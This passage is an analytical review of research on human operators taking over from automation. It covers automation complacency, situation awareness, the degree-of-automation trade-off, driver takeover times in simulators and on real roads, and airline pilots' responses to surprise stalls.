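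Researchers call it complacency when an operator trusts automation too much to check it properly. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those.

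Reliability here means the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected. For some participants it stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than those in the alternating group.

Long watching alone probably doesn't explain the missed failures, although the 20 minutes look like a vigilance decrement. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They missed failures when they also had to manage tracking and fuel, presumably because they had learned that the automation behaved predictably and gave their attention to work that needed it more. This suggests that the phone is a bigger problem for the driver than the dullness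 of the road.

The same result counts against the idea that having little to do dulls people in general, because the participants with the least to do were the best at noticing failures. However, it does not properly test Young and Stanton's theory. Noticing a wrong reading demands far less than handling an emergency, so a person with reduced capacity might manage only the first.

The routine in this experiment also failed much more often than the automation in an aircraft or a power station would. People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, and their detection stays better for some time after the signals become rare, so operators of very reliable equipment would probably miss more than these participants did. Because the experiment tested only whether participants noticed malfunctions and responded to them, its results support the missed-signal explanation but don't test the others.

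### Seeing the failure without understanding it

In 1988, Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. She writes that people who are out of the loop may not detect that the system has failed and may struggle to work out what state it is in.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested whether low situation awareness slows recovery when automation fails. Participants used an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions from stored knowledge, for a navigation task. The researchers varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, and then the program failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

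*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) summarises the experiment as showing that people who had become passive still knew the low-level information but understood less well what it meant. Missed signals cannot easily explain this pattern, and a better alarm would not have helped.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the options and so learn why one is better, while people who are given an answer can accept it without comparing them. But those who relied on the program also made fewer decisions of their own during the session, so some of their slowness could have come from lack of recent practice. Decision time alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

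Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, point out that passive monitoring covers several jobs. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a needle moving out of range. A supervisor may also choose plans and decide which parts of the work to take back. A passive information processor follows another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. An operator in any of these jobs may suddenly have to control the process directly, which requires planning, deciding and acting as well as watching.

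Researchers tested which functions people most need to keep: monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one or carrying it out. They gave thirty students a simulation with ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Depending on the level, each function was performed by a person, the computer or both together. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and students earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so students needed a strategy.

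Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, control returned to the student three times at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments and the students answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they decided on the strategy and the computer only helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped think of strategies.

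*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with thirty students. They recovered worse from automation failures if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. Their awareness did not fall overall as automation increased, so it does not explain the worse recovery. They may have lost their feel for doing the task, which is closer to fading skill. Awareness and recovery can be compared only loosely, though, because the students answered questions in some trials and faced failures in others.

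Taking control can itself reduce awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a study by Hainley and colleagues in which thirteen people flew a simulated lunar lander and took over different amounts of the flying from the automation. The more they controlled by hand, the higher their workload and the less they knew about altitude, fuel and hazards on the ground. The researchers measured awareness partly by what participants called out, so someone struggling with the controls might have known the fuel level but been too busy to say it. Even so, an operator who understands the situation at takeover may lose track of it while steering, and the resulting error would look the same as one caused by earlier inattention.

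### Does more automation make failures worse?

Degree of automation means how much of the work of sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. A navigation system with a low degree of automation might only show traffic reports. At successively higher degrees, it would also work out which roads were blocked, recommend a route, and drive it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis by members of their team in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It covered 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked, but with worse performance and lower situation awareness when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

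The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one ranking follows another. Average tau with degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for awareness. Tau doesn't measure how much worse people became. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure. With more automation, recovery got worse in five, stayed about the same in three and improved slightly in one. The results for recovery and awareness just reached significance, and only because the tests were one-sided. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10.

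The individual results are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. Seven experiments measured both recovery and awareness. As automation increased, both got worse in three experiments, neither got worse in three, and in one, recovery got worse while awareness held steady. All but the last result fit the explanation that lost awareness makes recovery worse.

The jump in workload at takeover explains these results less well. If it were the main problem, recovery should suffer most where automation had made the earlier work easiest. But in three of the five experiments where recovery got worse, including Endsley and Kiris's, people's workload ratings didn't fall consistently as automation increased. Ratings are crude and the experiments were small, so these results don't rule out an effect of the jump, but they do mean that recovery can get worse without much sign of a jump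 in workload.

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing the action for them. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because someone who still has to choose the action must think about what the information means.

### The nuclear operators

Very few of the 18 experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the same predictions with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, which had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to find and manage the fault.

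With more automation, the crews did not manage these faults significantly worse, and their situation awareness scores went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the part that failed was a plant valve, while the automation under test, the procedure system, kept working. A more capable procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the effect would have required the procedure system to stop or give bad advice.

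Nobody in the simulator had to take over from the automation, so the experiment could not show whether operators do that badly. It does provide evidence on the separate concern that working with a highly automated assistant leaves operators too detached to notice trouble in the plant. The crews' performance showed no sign of this.

The awareness measure is also open to question. Operators were asked how important various plant readings were at a given time, and Wickens and colleagues argue that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An experienced operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

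Wickens and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They wanted more weight given to the operators' reports of more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. But the operators may simply share the common belief that automation has this effect, and their performance did not show this effect. Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews in each condition were too few to reveal a difference. They are probably right, since comparing eight crews with themselves would reliably detect only a difference of more than about one standard deviation. However, the 2014 meta-analysis had described the same lack of power in the experiments it pooled.

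In a reply to Kaber's concerns, Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more general doubt that laboratory data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they would rather build design principles from studies of complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether their effect occurs in such settings.

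Findings about nuclear operators may not apply to other people who take over from automation. Nuclear operators work in crews, train extensively and often have minutes to think, which could make up for a loss of awareness. A driver is usually alone, has no special training and has only seconds to respond. In those respects, drivers are more like the students in laboratory experiments, although the laboratory tasks do not resemble driving.

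### A drop in automation that everyone expected

None of these experiments isolates the harm caused by the change itself. *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, by Wei and Wieringa at Delft University of Technology, comes closest. They told participants in advance when the automation would fail and which parts would fail, and the screen also announced the change, so participants did not have to detect or diagnose a fault.

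Six male students controlled a simulated process with 12 linked parts, bringing each part's output to a target value and keeping it there. After 90 minutes of training, they did six 18-minute sessions. In the first two sessions, the division of work between student and computer stayed the same. In the other four, the computer handed some of its parts over to the student after nine minutes. The table shows average performance, on a scale where 10 is perfect. A degree of automation of 0 means the student controlled everything.

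| Session | Degree of automation before and after | Performance before the change | First 3 minutes after | 6 to 9 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 to 0.17 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.67 to 0.16 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.53 to 0 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 0.70 to 0.28 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Unsurprisingly, performance fell every time students suddenly had more to control. They worked throughout the second session with the same division of labour that they had after the change in the third, so comparing the two sessions helps to show how much the change itself contributed. Students scored 7.7 halfway through the second session and 7.1 at the same point in the third, just after the change. Of the total fall of 1.8 points, about 1.2 therefore came from having more to do and about 0.6 from having only just started doing it.

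The estimate of 0.6 points is uncertain because there were only six students. The later recovery was not statistically significant, and there was none in the last session. Practice could have hidden part of the drop in performance, since everyone did the sessions in the same order. But people may do badly in the first few minutes of any manual work, even without automation beforehand. Scores for the opening minutes of the second session would help to settle this, but Wei and Wieringa reported scores only for the second half of each six-minute interval.

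Wei and Wieringa also reported that mental load peaked just after the change, but this does not support the popular claim because the students did not rate those minutes separately. The students rated each six-minute interval as a whole, and the middle interval contained three minutes before the change and three after it. Wei and Wieringa assumed that the middle rating was an average of the two halves, so they doubled it and subtracted the rating for the first interval. In the third session, this turned a rating of about 64 into an estimate of 98 for the minutes after the change. The students' rating for the final interval was 78.

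Reversing the formula for all four sessions gives ratings of about 64, 89, 85 and 76 for the interval with the change, and the students gave higher ratings to the final interval every time. There was a peak only if the students were really averaging, rather than mostly rating how hard the work felt when the question appeared.

The dip in performance does not depend on that formula, but it is too large and lasts too long to be a switch cost of the kind Rogers and Monsell measured. Losing a few hundred milliseconds on the first response would hardly change a three-minute average. The students more likely needed time to learn how the newly manual parts behaved and affected one another. If so, most of the dip came from catching up, and it should have been smaller for a student who had followed those parts closely while the computer ran them.

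## Driving studies of taking back control

Wei and Wieringa's students knew when the automation would fail and could see the whole process on a screen, but a driver who has been reading must first find out what is happening on the road. Researchers have tested this situation in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in simulators, and most use a similar design.

Gold and colleagues ran an early takeover study in 2013. They seated 32 BMW employees in a complete car body on a moving platform and let the automation drive at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. For 30 seconds at a time, the drivers searched for targets on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console, with a running score to keep them interested. The researchers had told them the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved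 into the middle lane and revealed a crash ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up, when half the drivers were five seconds from reaching the crash and half were seven. They could either brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty.

Another 17 employees drove the same road by hand, with no warning sound and apparently no tablet. After exclusions, Gold and colleagues analysed 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones.

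### Hands, inputs and stable control

Researchers time takeovers in at least three ways. They can stop timing when the driver's hands or feet are back on the controls, when the driver makes the first deliberate input, or when the driver has the car under stable control. The second measure is called takeover time. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the driver turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down, because smaller movements only steady the car. Many later experiments use the same thresholds.

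Drivers seem to put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another. If drivers reach for the wheel equally fast in easy and difficult situations, we can't tell from that time whether they will cope.

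Other experiments also show that drivers can respond promptly but then drive less well. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes one in which drivers watched a video, read the news or had no side task. The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked at the road, touched the wheel or switched the automation off, but the drivers who had been watching or reading then steered less well. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless car project, summarises a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than when they had been driving all along.

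The best-known estimate of how long drivers take to regain stable control of the steering is 35 to 40 seconds, much longer than any typical takeover time. It comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds and then a great many over the next 10 to 15 seconds.

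The often-repeated 40-second figure comes from a small study. Merat and colleagues recruited 46 drivers, and the degrees of freedom in their statistics imply that only 20 to 26 of them contributed to the results for that minute. There was no hazard when the automation switched off, so drivers had no reason to hurry. The car's position in its lane varied least during the first ten seconds, which suggests the slow start was not dangerous in itself. The worst period came just afterwards, when drivers had begun to steer and were overcorrecting.

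*Getting the driver back into the loop* takes a more optimistic view of earlier research. According to its summary, drivers in simple traffic can stabilise the car within a few seconds, but they make better tactical decisions if the handover is longer. The two accounts may differ partly because researchers disagree on what counts as stable. Merat and colleagues looked for the point at which steering stopped changing from one five-second interval to the next. This is a strict test, because a driver could easily stay in her lane well before she met it.

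### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest pooled analysis, covering 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each condition in each experiment, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In one experiment near the lower end, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. The figure of 2.72 seconds therefore describes a typical experiment rather than a typical driver. Zhang and colleagues also give a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the averages differ between conditions and experiments, not how much drivers differ from one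 another.

Most drivers take back control fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds with no side task and 6.1 seconds when drivers were reading a magazine, according to Jarosch and colleagues. Eriksson and Stanton also report, in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), that times varied more among drivers with a side task. The slowest response without the magazine, in what appear to be the same simulator drives, took almost 26 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 800 metres. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore advises designers to plan for the range of times rather than the average.

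A worked example shows how much an average can hide. At 110 km/h a car covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds. Suppose that individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail. Both the shape and the standard deviation are assumptions made for illustration, and 1.5 seconds is a little wider than the spread in many simulator experiments. If X is the takeover time, then ln X has a normal distribution with variance and mean

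σ² = ln(1 + 1.5²/2.72²) ≈ 0.27

μ = ln(2.72) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.87

| Takeover time longer than | Share of drivers | Distance covered by then at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 s (the median) | 50% | 73 m |
| 4 s | 16% | 122 m |
| 7 s | 2% | 214 m |

With a time budget of seven seconds, 98% of these drivers would respond before the time ran out, but one who first responds at 6.9 seconds will still hit the obstacle. A driver who can only brake, and brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 67 metres to stop. She must therefore start braking within 4.8 seconds, and about 9% of the drivers in the example would not.

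The example could be too pessimistic, because drivers respond faster when they see that a situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent experiments. But experimental averages leave out the worst cases, because drivers who never respond have no takeover time and researchers usually exclude them. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on such extreme cases, including drivers who have fallen asleep, and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

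Missed signals can also make some responses very slow. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers doing a visual task sometimes failed to notice a takeover request that was only visual. It took 20.1 seconds for 95% of drivers to respond, compared with 5.6 seconds in the comparison condition. These slow responses are consistent with drivers missing the signal, and are not evidence that drivers struggled once they knew they had to act.

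### What changes the time and what changes the quality

Takeover quality means how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after resuming control. Measures include crashes, the hardest braking or swerving, lane position, and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would have hit something if nobody had changed speed or direction. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* and reported their findings on takeover time and quality separately. The table sets their findings on quality beside the average differences in takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found when experimenters changed one factor and held the rest constant.

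| Change | Takeover time (Zhang and colleagues) | Takeover quality (McDonald and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s longer | Better: fewer crashes, gentler braking and steering |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 1.33 s longer | Worse: larger lane deviations and closer following than with a mounted device |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer | Worse: more crashes, harder braking and swerving |
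| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter | Better: fewer crashes, gentler manoeuvres |

A change in takeover time does not by itself show whether drivers have become safer. A longer time budget and a handheld phone each add about 1.3 seconds to takeover time, but the longer budget makes takeovers safer and the phone makes them more dangerous. Drivers with a longer budget use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position in the seat, while drivers holding a phone use it to find somewhere to put the phone down.

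#### Urgency

McDonald and colleagues estimate that drivers take over 0.27 seconds later for each extra second in the time budget, which leaves most of the added time for the manoeuvre. They cite a similar increase of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in emergencies during manual driving. Drivers therefore ordinarily respond later when they have more time, and this is not a sign that automation has dulled them. The increase levels off in some experiments. In one that Liang and colleagues summarise, average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.5 seconds with an 11-second budget, and was 3.1 seconds with a 15-second budget.

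Seven seconds is the most common time budget in these experiments, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. Liang and colleagues tabulate experiments whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. They subtracted the takeover time from each recommended budget and found that drivers had about six seconds left on average, more than twice as long as they took to make the first input. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia as evidence that the budget affects both takeover time and what happens afterwards. Too long a budget may also have drawbacks, because a driver who sees no problem ahead could mistake the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

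#### Side tasks

Takeover time depends more consistently on what drivers are doing with their hands and bodies than on what they are thinking about. Jarosch and colleagues report that on real roads, drivers reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch the automation off, and drivers playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5. Drivers who had turned round to search through a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds. Jarosch and colleagues found much smaller and less consistent effects for tasks on mounted screens. Across all the experiments, Zhang and colleagues put the average effect of a visual task at only 0.29 seconds when the driver's hands were free.

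#### Traffic

In heavier traffic the driver has to check whether the next lane is free. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber in which young drivers with no side task took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic, 3.3 in medium traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. A 2017 analysis that McDonald and colleagues describe found the longest takeover times at about 16 vehicles per kilometre, with faster responses in both lighter and denser traffic. The researchers suggested that drivers hesitate most at intermediate densities, because in very light traffic they can see at once that they can change lanes, and in very dense traffic that they can't. This fits the idea that drivers spend much of the takeover time understanding the situation, because the hand and foot movements are the same at any traffic density.

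#### Earlier takeovers

Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Most of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled tested each driver more than once, so the overall average of 2.72 seconds includes many practised responses. A driver who has not had to take over for months may be closer to the first-time figures. When drivers could anticipate the request to take over, such as from the weather or a regular schedule, they responded about 0.5 seconds sooner, although this estimate comes from five or fewer experiments. Surprise and inexperience both appear to slow drivers by more than the 200 milliseconds or so that people lose when switching tasks in the laboratory.

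### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had five seconds to take over made their first input after 2.1 seconds on average, and those who had seven made it after 2.9. The faster group did not drive better. More of them braked instead of just steering round the crash, although the middle lane was empty. Three of them clearly had too little time and stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so several takeovers that seemed successful could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

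Quick but poorly informed responses like these are consistent with a loss of situation awareness. Braking is sensible when the driver does not yet know what is beside her, because it gives her more time to decide.

Short takeover times do not themselves cause bad driving. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers respond fastest in urgent situations, which often require an evasive manoeuvre whoever is driving. Comparing fast and slow takeovers across experiments therefore partly compares dangerous situations with safe ones. It is fairer to compare drivers in the same situation, where a driver who responds sooner has more time to steer gently, provided she knows where to go.

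It is also unclear how much bad driving after a takeover comes just from starting late. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis by Happee and others suggesting that delay might account for the whole difference between automated and manual driving. A driver who starts a second late has to turn or brake harder, even if her skill and understanding are perfect.

Gold and colleagues' results provide a rough test of whether delay is the whole problem. Drivers taking over from automation with a seven-second budget had about 4.1 seconds left after their first input, while people who had been driving manually and saw the crash five seconds ahead had about 3.8. Despite having slightly more time left, the automated group had a peak acceleration averaging 5.7 metres per second squared, about twice the manual group's 2.9. Something other than lost time apparently made them steer or brake harder. However,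 the manual group contained only five people, and the figure for when they responded excludes one who had moved before the crash came into view.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so drivers there may feel less pressure to act. In a 2019 paper, Favarò and others collected 1,143 takeovers on the road, reported by four manufacturers of automated vehicles. From these figures, Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. They conclude that response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

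Differences between the drivers may explain more of the gap than the road does. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers responded to 272 failures of the automation in an average of 0.84 seconds each. They were professionals whose job was to watch for trouble and step in. In most simulator experiments, the participants were members of the public or students who were looking at something else at a researcher's request.

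The manufacturers' averages also ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. All the takeovers happened in real vehicles, so the setting cannot explain this nearly fourfold difference. The overall average of 1.14 seconds does not weight the four companies equally. Even if three of them had averaged 0.83 seconds, equal weighting would have given 1.40, so companies that reported more takeovers must count for more. The slowest company can have contributed no more than about one takeover in seven, so the overall average mainly describes the companies whose drivers took over fastest.

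Ordinary drivers on real roads are a better comparison, and they are much slower. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, had 12 people drive a Tesla on British motorways with Autopilot switched on, and 26 others drive a simulated motorway. A computerised voice asked them to resume control at short intervals when nothing was wrong. The median time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. Even the road drivers took nearly three times as long as the test drivers' average. Urgency could account for part of the difference, since the Tesla drivers were in no hurry and some of the test drivers may have been.

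Even the 1.5 seconds may not measure the effect of the road. The insurers required the Tesla drivers to take extra training, and all of them had used driver assistance systems before, unlike the people in the simulator. They could also resume control by braking, steering or pushing a lever beside the wheel, while drivers in the simulator had to find and press a button on a central touchscreen, which would slow most people down. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but think the driving environment accounts for most of the gap, because earlier comparisons of other in-car tasks found effects of a similar size.

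They also argue that simulator results are valid in relative terms, citing a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times on the road and in the simulator. But they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Two sorted lists always rise together, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The correlation shows that both sets have a similar long-tailed shape. To show that simulators predict relative effects, researchers would need to change something, such as the side task, in both settings and find similar effects.

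Some indirect evidence suggests that simulator findings may apply to real roads. Handheld reading slowed drivers by about 1.5 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, and drivers on real roads were also 1.5 seconds slower with a magazine than with a mounted game. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism, although they grouped real cars with the most realistic simulators. Simulator findings about what makes takeovers slower are therefore probably more reliable than their exact times. Neither the simulators nor the test fleets show how an ordinary owner responds after months of uneventful automated driving.

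### Comparisons with manual driving

Measuring the effect of automation requires a control group who meet the same hazard while already driving, but most studies, including some of the most cited, lack one. Merat and colleagues' experiment had a "baseline" drive, but the automation was on for nearly all of that too, so their 40 seconds cannot show how the same drivers would have steered if they had been in control throughout. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared two settings but included no manual drive, and the manufacturers' figures cover only takeovers. Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds is also a takeover time, so it doesn't show how much automation delayed drivers' responses.

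Some studies compare automation with manual driving. Gold and colleagues' main experiment is one. Another is *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, which tested 32 people with automation and 16 in a baseline condition. McDonald and colleagues list about ten experiments with a manual group or condition, by researchers including Radlmayr, Louw, Madigan, Dogan and Vogelpohl. Drivers generally responded later after automation than they did in emergencies while driving manually. Depending on the experiment, they also kept a less steady lane position or speed, braked or swerved harder, came closer to other vehicles or crashed more often.

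In Gold and colleagues' five-second condition, drivers who had been using automation made their first input after 2.1 seconds and manual drivers after 1.2, which suggests that taking over added about 0.9 seconds. A laboratory switch cost of 200 milliseconds would account for less than a quarter of that delay. The drivers who had been using automation also had to look up from the tablet, find the crash and get their hands back on the wheel. Fading skill is an unlikely cause, because they had been away from the controls for less than 20 minutes.

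Even this comparison combines two changes. The automated group had stopped driving and were also looking at a tablet, while the manual group had apparently done neither. A driver who looks at a tablet while steering would also be slow to notice a crash. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers need to compare automated and manual drivers who are all doing the same side task, or who are all watching the road. Some manual groups in McDonald and colleagues' review did have a side task, which makes them more useful for this purpose. Even with the same task, though, people who are steering may divide their attention differently and look at the road more or less often than people who are not.

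None of these designs isolates the jump in mental effort, but some of the side-task experiments vary its size. If the jump were the main cause of poor takeovers, drivers who were already doing difficult mental work should do better. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, drivers played a spoken game of twenty questions until they were asked to take over. Their eye movements showed that the game took mental effort, but it had no significant effect on takeover time or quality. McDonald and colleagues seem to have read the same experiment differently, because they list it among those in which a side task left drivers closer to a collision. The busier drivers did no better on either reading, which counts against the jump as the main cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because the game could have both reduced the jump and distracted drivers from the road.

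Young and Stanton proposed that having little to do reduces people's capacity. If so, longer periods of automated driving should also make takeovers worse. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment that compared takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes. Drivers were slower to look at the road after 20 minutes, but their takeover time was not significantly longer. Three other experiments found no significant difference in response times between alert drivers and drivers tired by monotony. In another, drivers monitored a 40-minute automated drive. As it went on, they detected fewer of the signals they were watching for and responded to them more slowly. A monotonous drive therefore seems to affect drivers' ability to notice things more than their ability to act.

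The best evidence that the switch itself makes driving worse comes from steering. According to McDonald and colleagues, Russell and others found in 2016 that people made more small steering corrections after taking over than in ordinary driving, and that the difference disappeared after ten takeovers. These people already knew how to drive, so they were probably getting practice at going from not steering to steering. Drivers who rarely have to take over will get very little of that practice.

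## Simulator studies of pilots and ships' officers

Practice does not prevent all errors by pilots, although ten takeovers were enough to bring drivers back to normal in Russell's steering experiment. Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators and work with automation every day, and they cope with most emergencies. But in experiments, surprised pilots have skipped steps they had practised the same day, and experienced pilots have flown well by hand while losing track of where they were.

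### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a flash. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) describe a reflex that comes within about a tenth of a second and makes the person blink, raise the shoulders and bend the elbows. If the threat continues, a stress response follows, with rapid breathing and a faster heartbeat.

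Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they find. It can occur without startle, as when a pilot discovers a slow, silent loss of airspeed. A thunderclap can startle even a pilot who expects a storm. According to Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, automation surprises pilots quite often, usually without consequences.

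Landman and colleagues attribute the harm to the way people store knowledge. Facts and procedures that belong together form a "frame", and people interpret new information through whichever frame is active. A pilot who thinks she is in a normal climb has the climb procedures ready. If the aircraft then does something that doesn't fit, she has to notice the mismatch, give up the old explanation and find a better one before she can recall the right procedure. A pilot who expects the event has completed most of these steps beforehand.

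Stress makes it harder to find a new frame because it shifts people from analysis towards intuition, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. They may seize on a frame they used recently, even if it only partly fits. A long period of automatic flight can make finding a new frame harder still by leaving the pilot mentally unprepared. EASA, the European aviation regulator, similarly warns that pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that occurs to them. Surprise can therefore delay a pilot's response or lead the pilot to act quickly but wrongly.

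### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman and colleagues tested this on 20 male airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The test event was a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The pilots first heard a briefing on the standard recovery procedure and practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator. They repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

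Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half had the surprise first. Both times, he was flying straight and level by hand when a strong tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator tilted the nose up. In the expected version, the researchers had told him a stall would come as he crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, he believed the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion. This time the stall came about five seconds before the landmark, just after the researchers had asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

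The researchers used the simulator's records to check four steps of the recovery.

| Step | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust at least two seconds before moving the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
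| Respond to stall warnings within two seconds and avoid setting off another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot completed more steps when surprised. Pilots made their first control input after 4.1 seconds when surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall. Even so, every pilot recovered without approaching a dangerous limit, and they lost only about 200 feet more height when surprised.

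The pilots were looking at the sickness scale when the stall began, so the extra two seconds do not measure surprise alone. Starting late could also have caused some of the missed steps. The simulator made one wing stall before the other, so the aircraft rolled if the pilot did not act. One pilot who had completed all four steps when he expected the stall took about six seconds to respond when surprised. By then he had a roll to correct, so he used full roll control while pushing the nose down, and failed the second step. Starting late explains the forgotten trim less well, because pilots could have used the trim at any point in the recovery.

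The jump in mental effort was nearly the same in both versions of the experiment, so it cannot explain why the pilots completed fewer than half as many steps when they did not expect the stall. In both versions, they went from level flight to the same stall, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute. They rated their workload at 12.0 out of 20 when they expected the stall and 13.2 when they did not. Fading skill cannot explain the difference either, since each pilot had practised the recovery shortly beforehand and was compared with himself. The most likely causes are surprise and looking away, and a real emergency often involves both.

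No automation handed over control, though, so these pilots were not out of the loop in the usual sense. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice session was too short to make the pilots proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

### Newer experiments on startle and urgency

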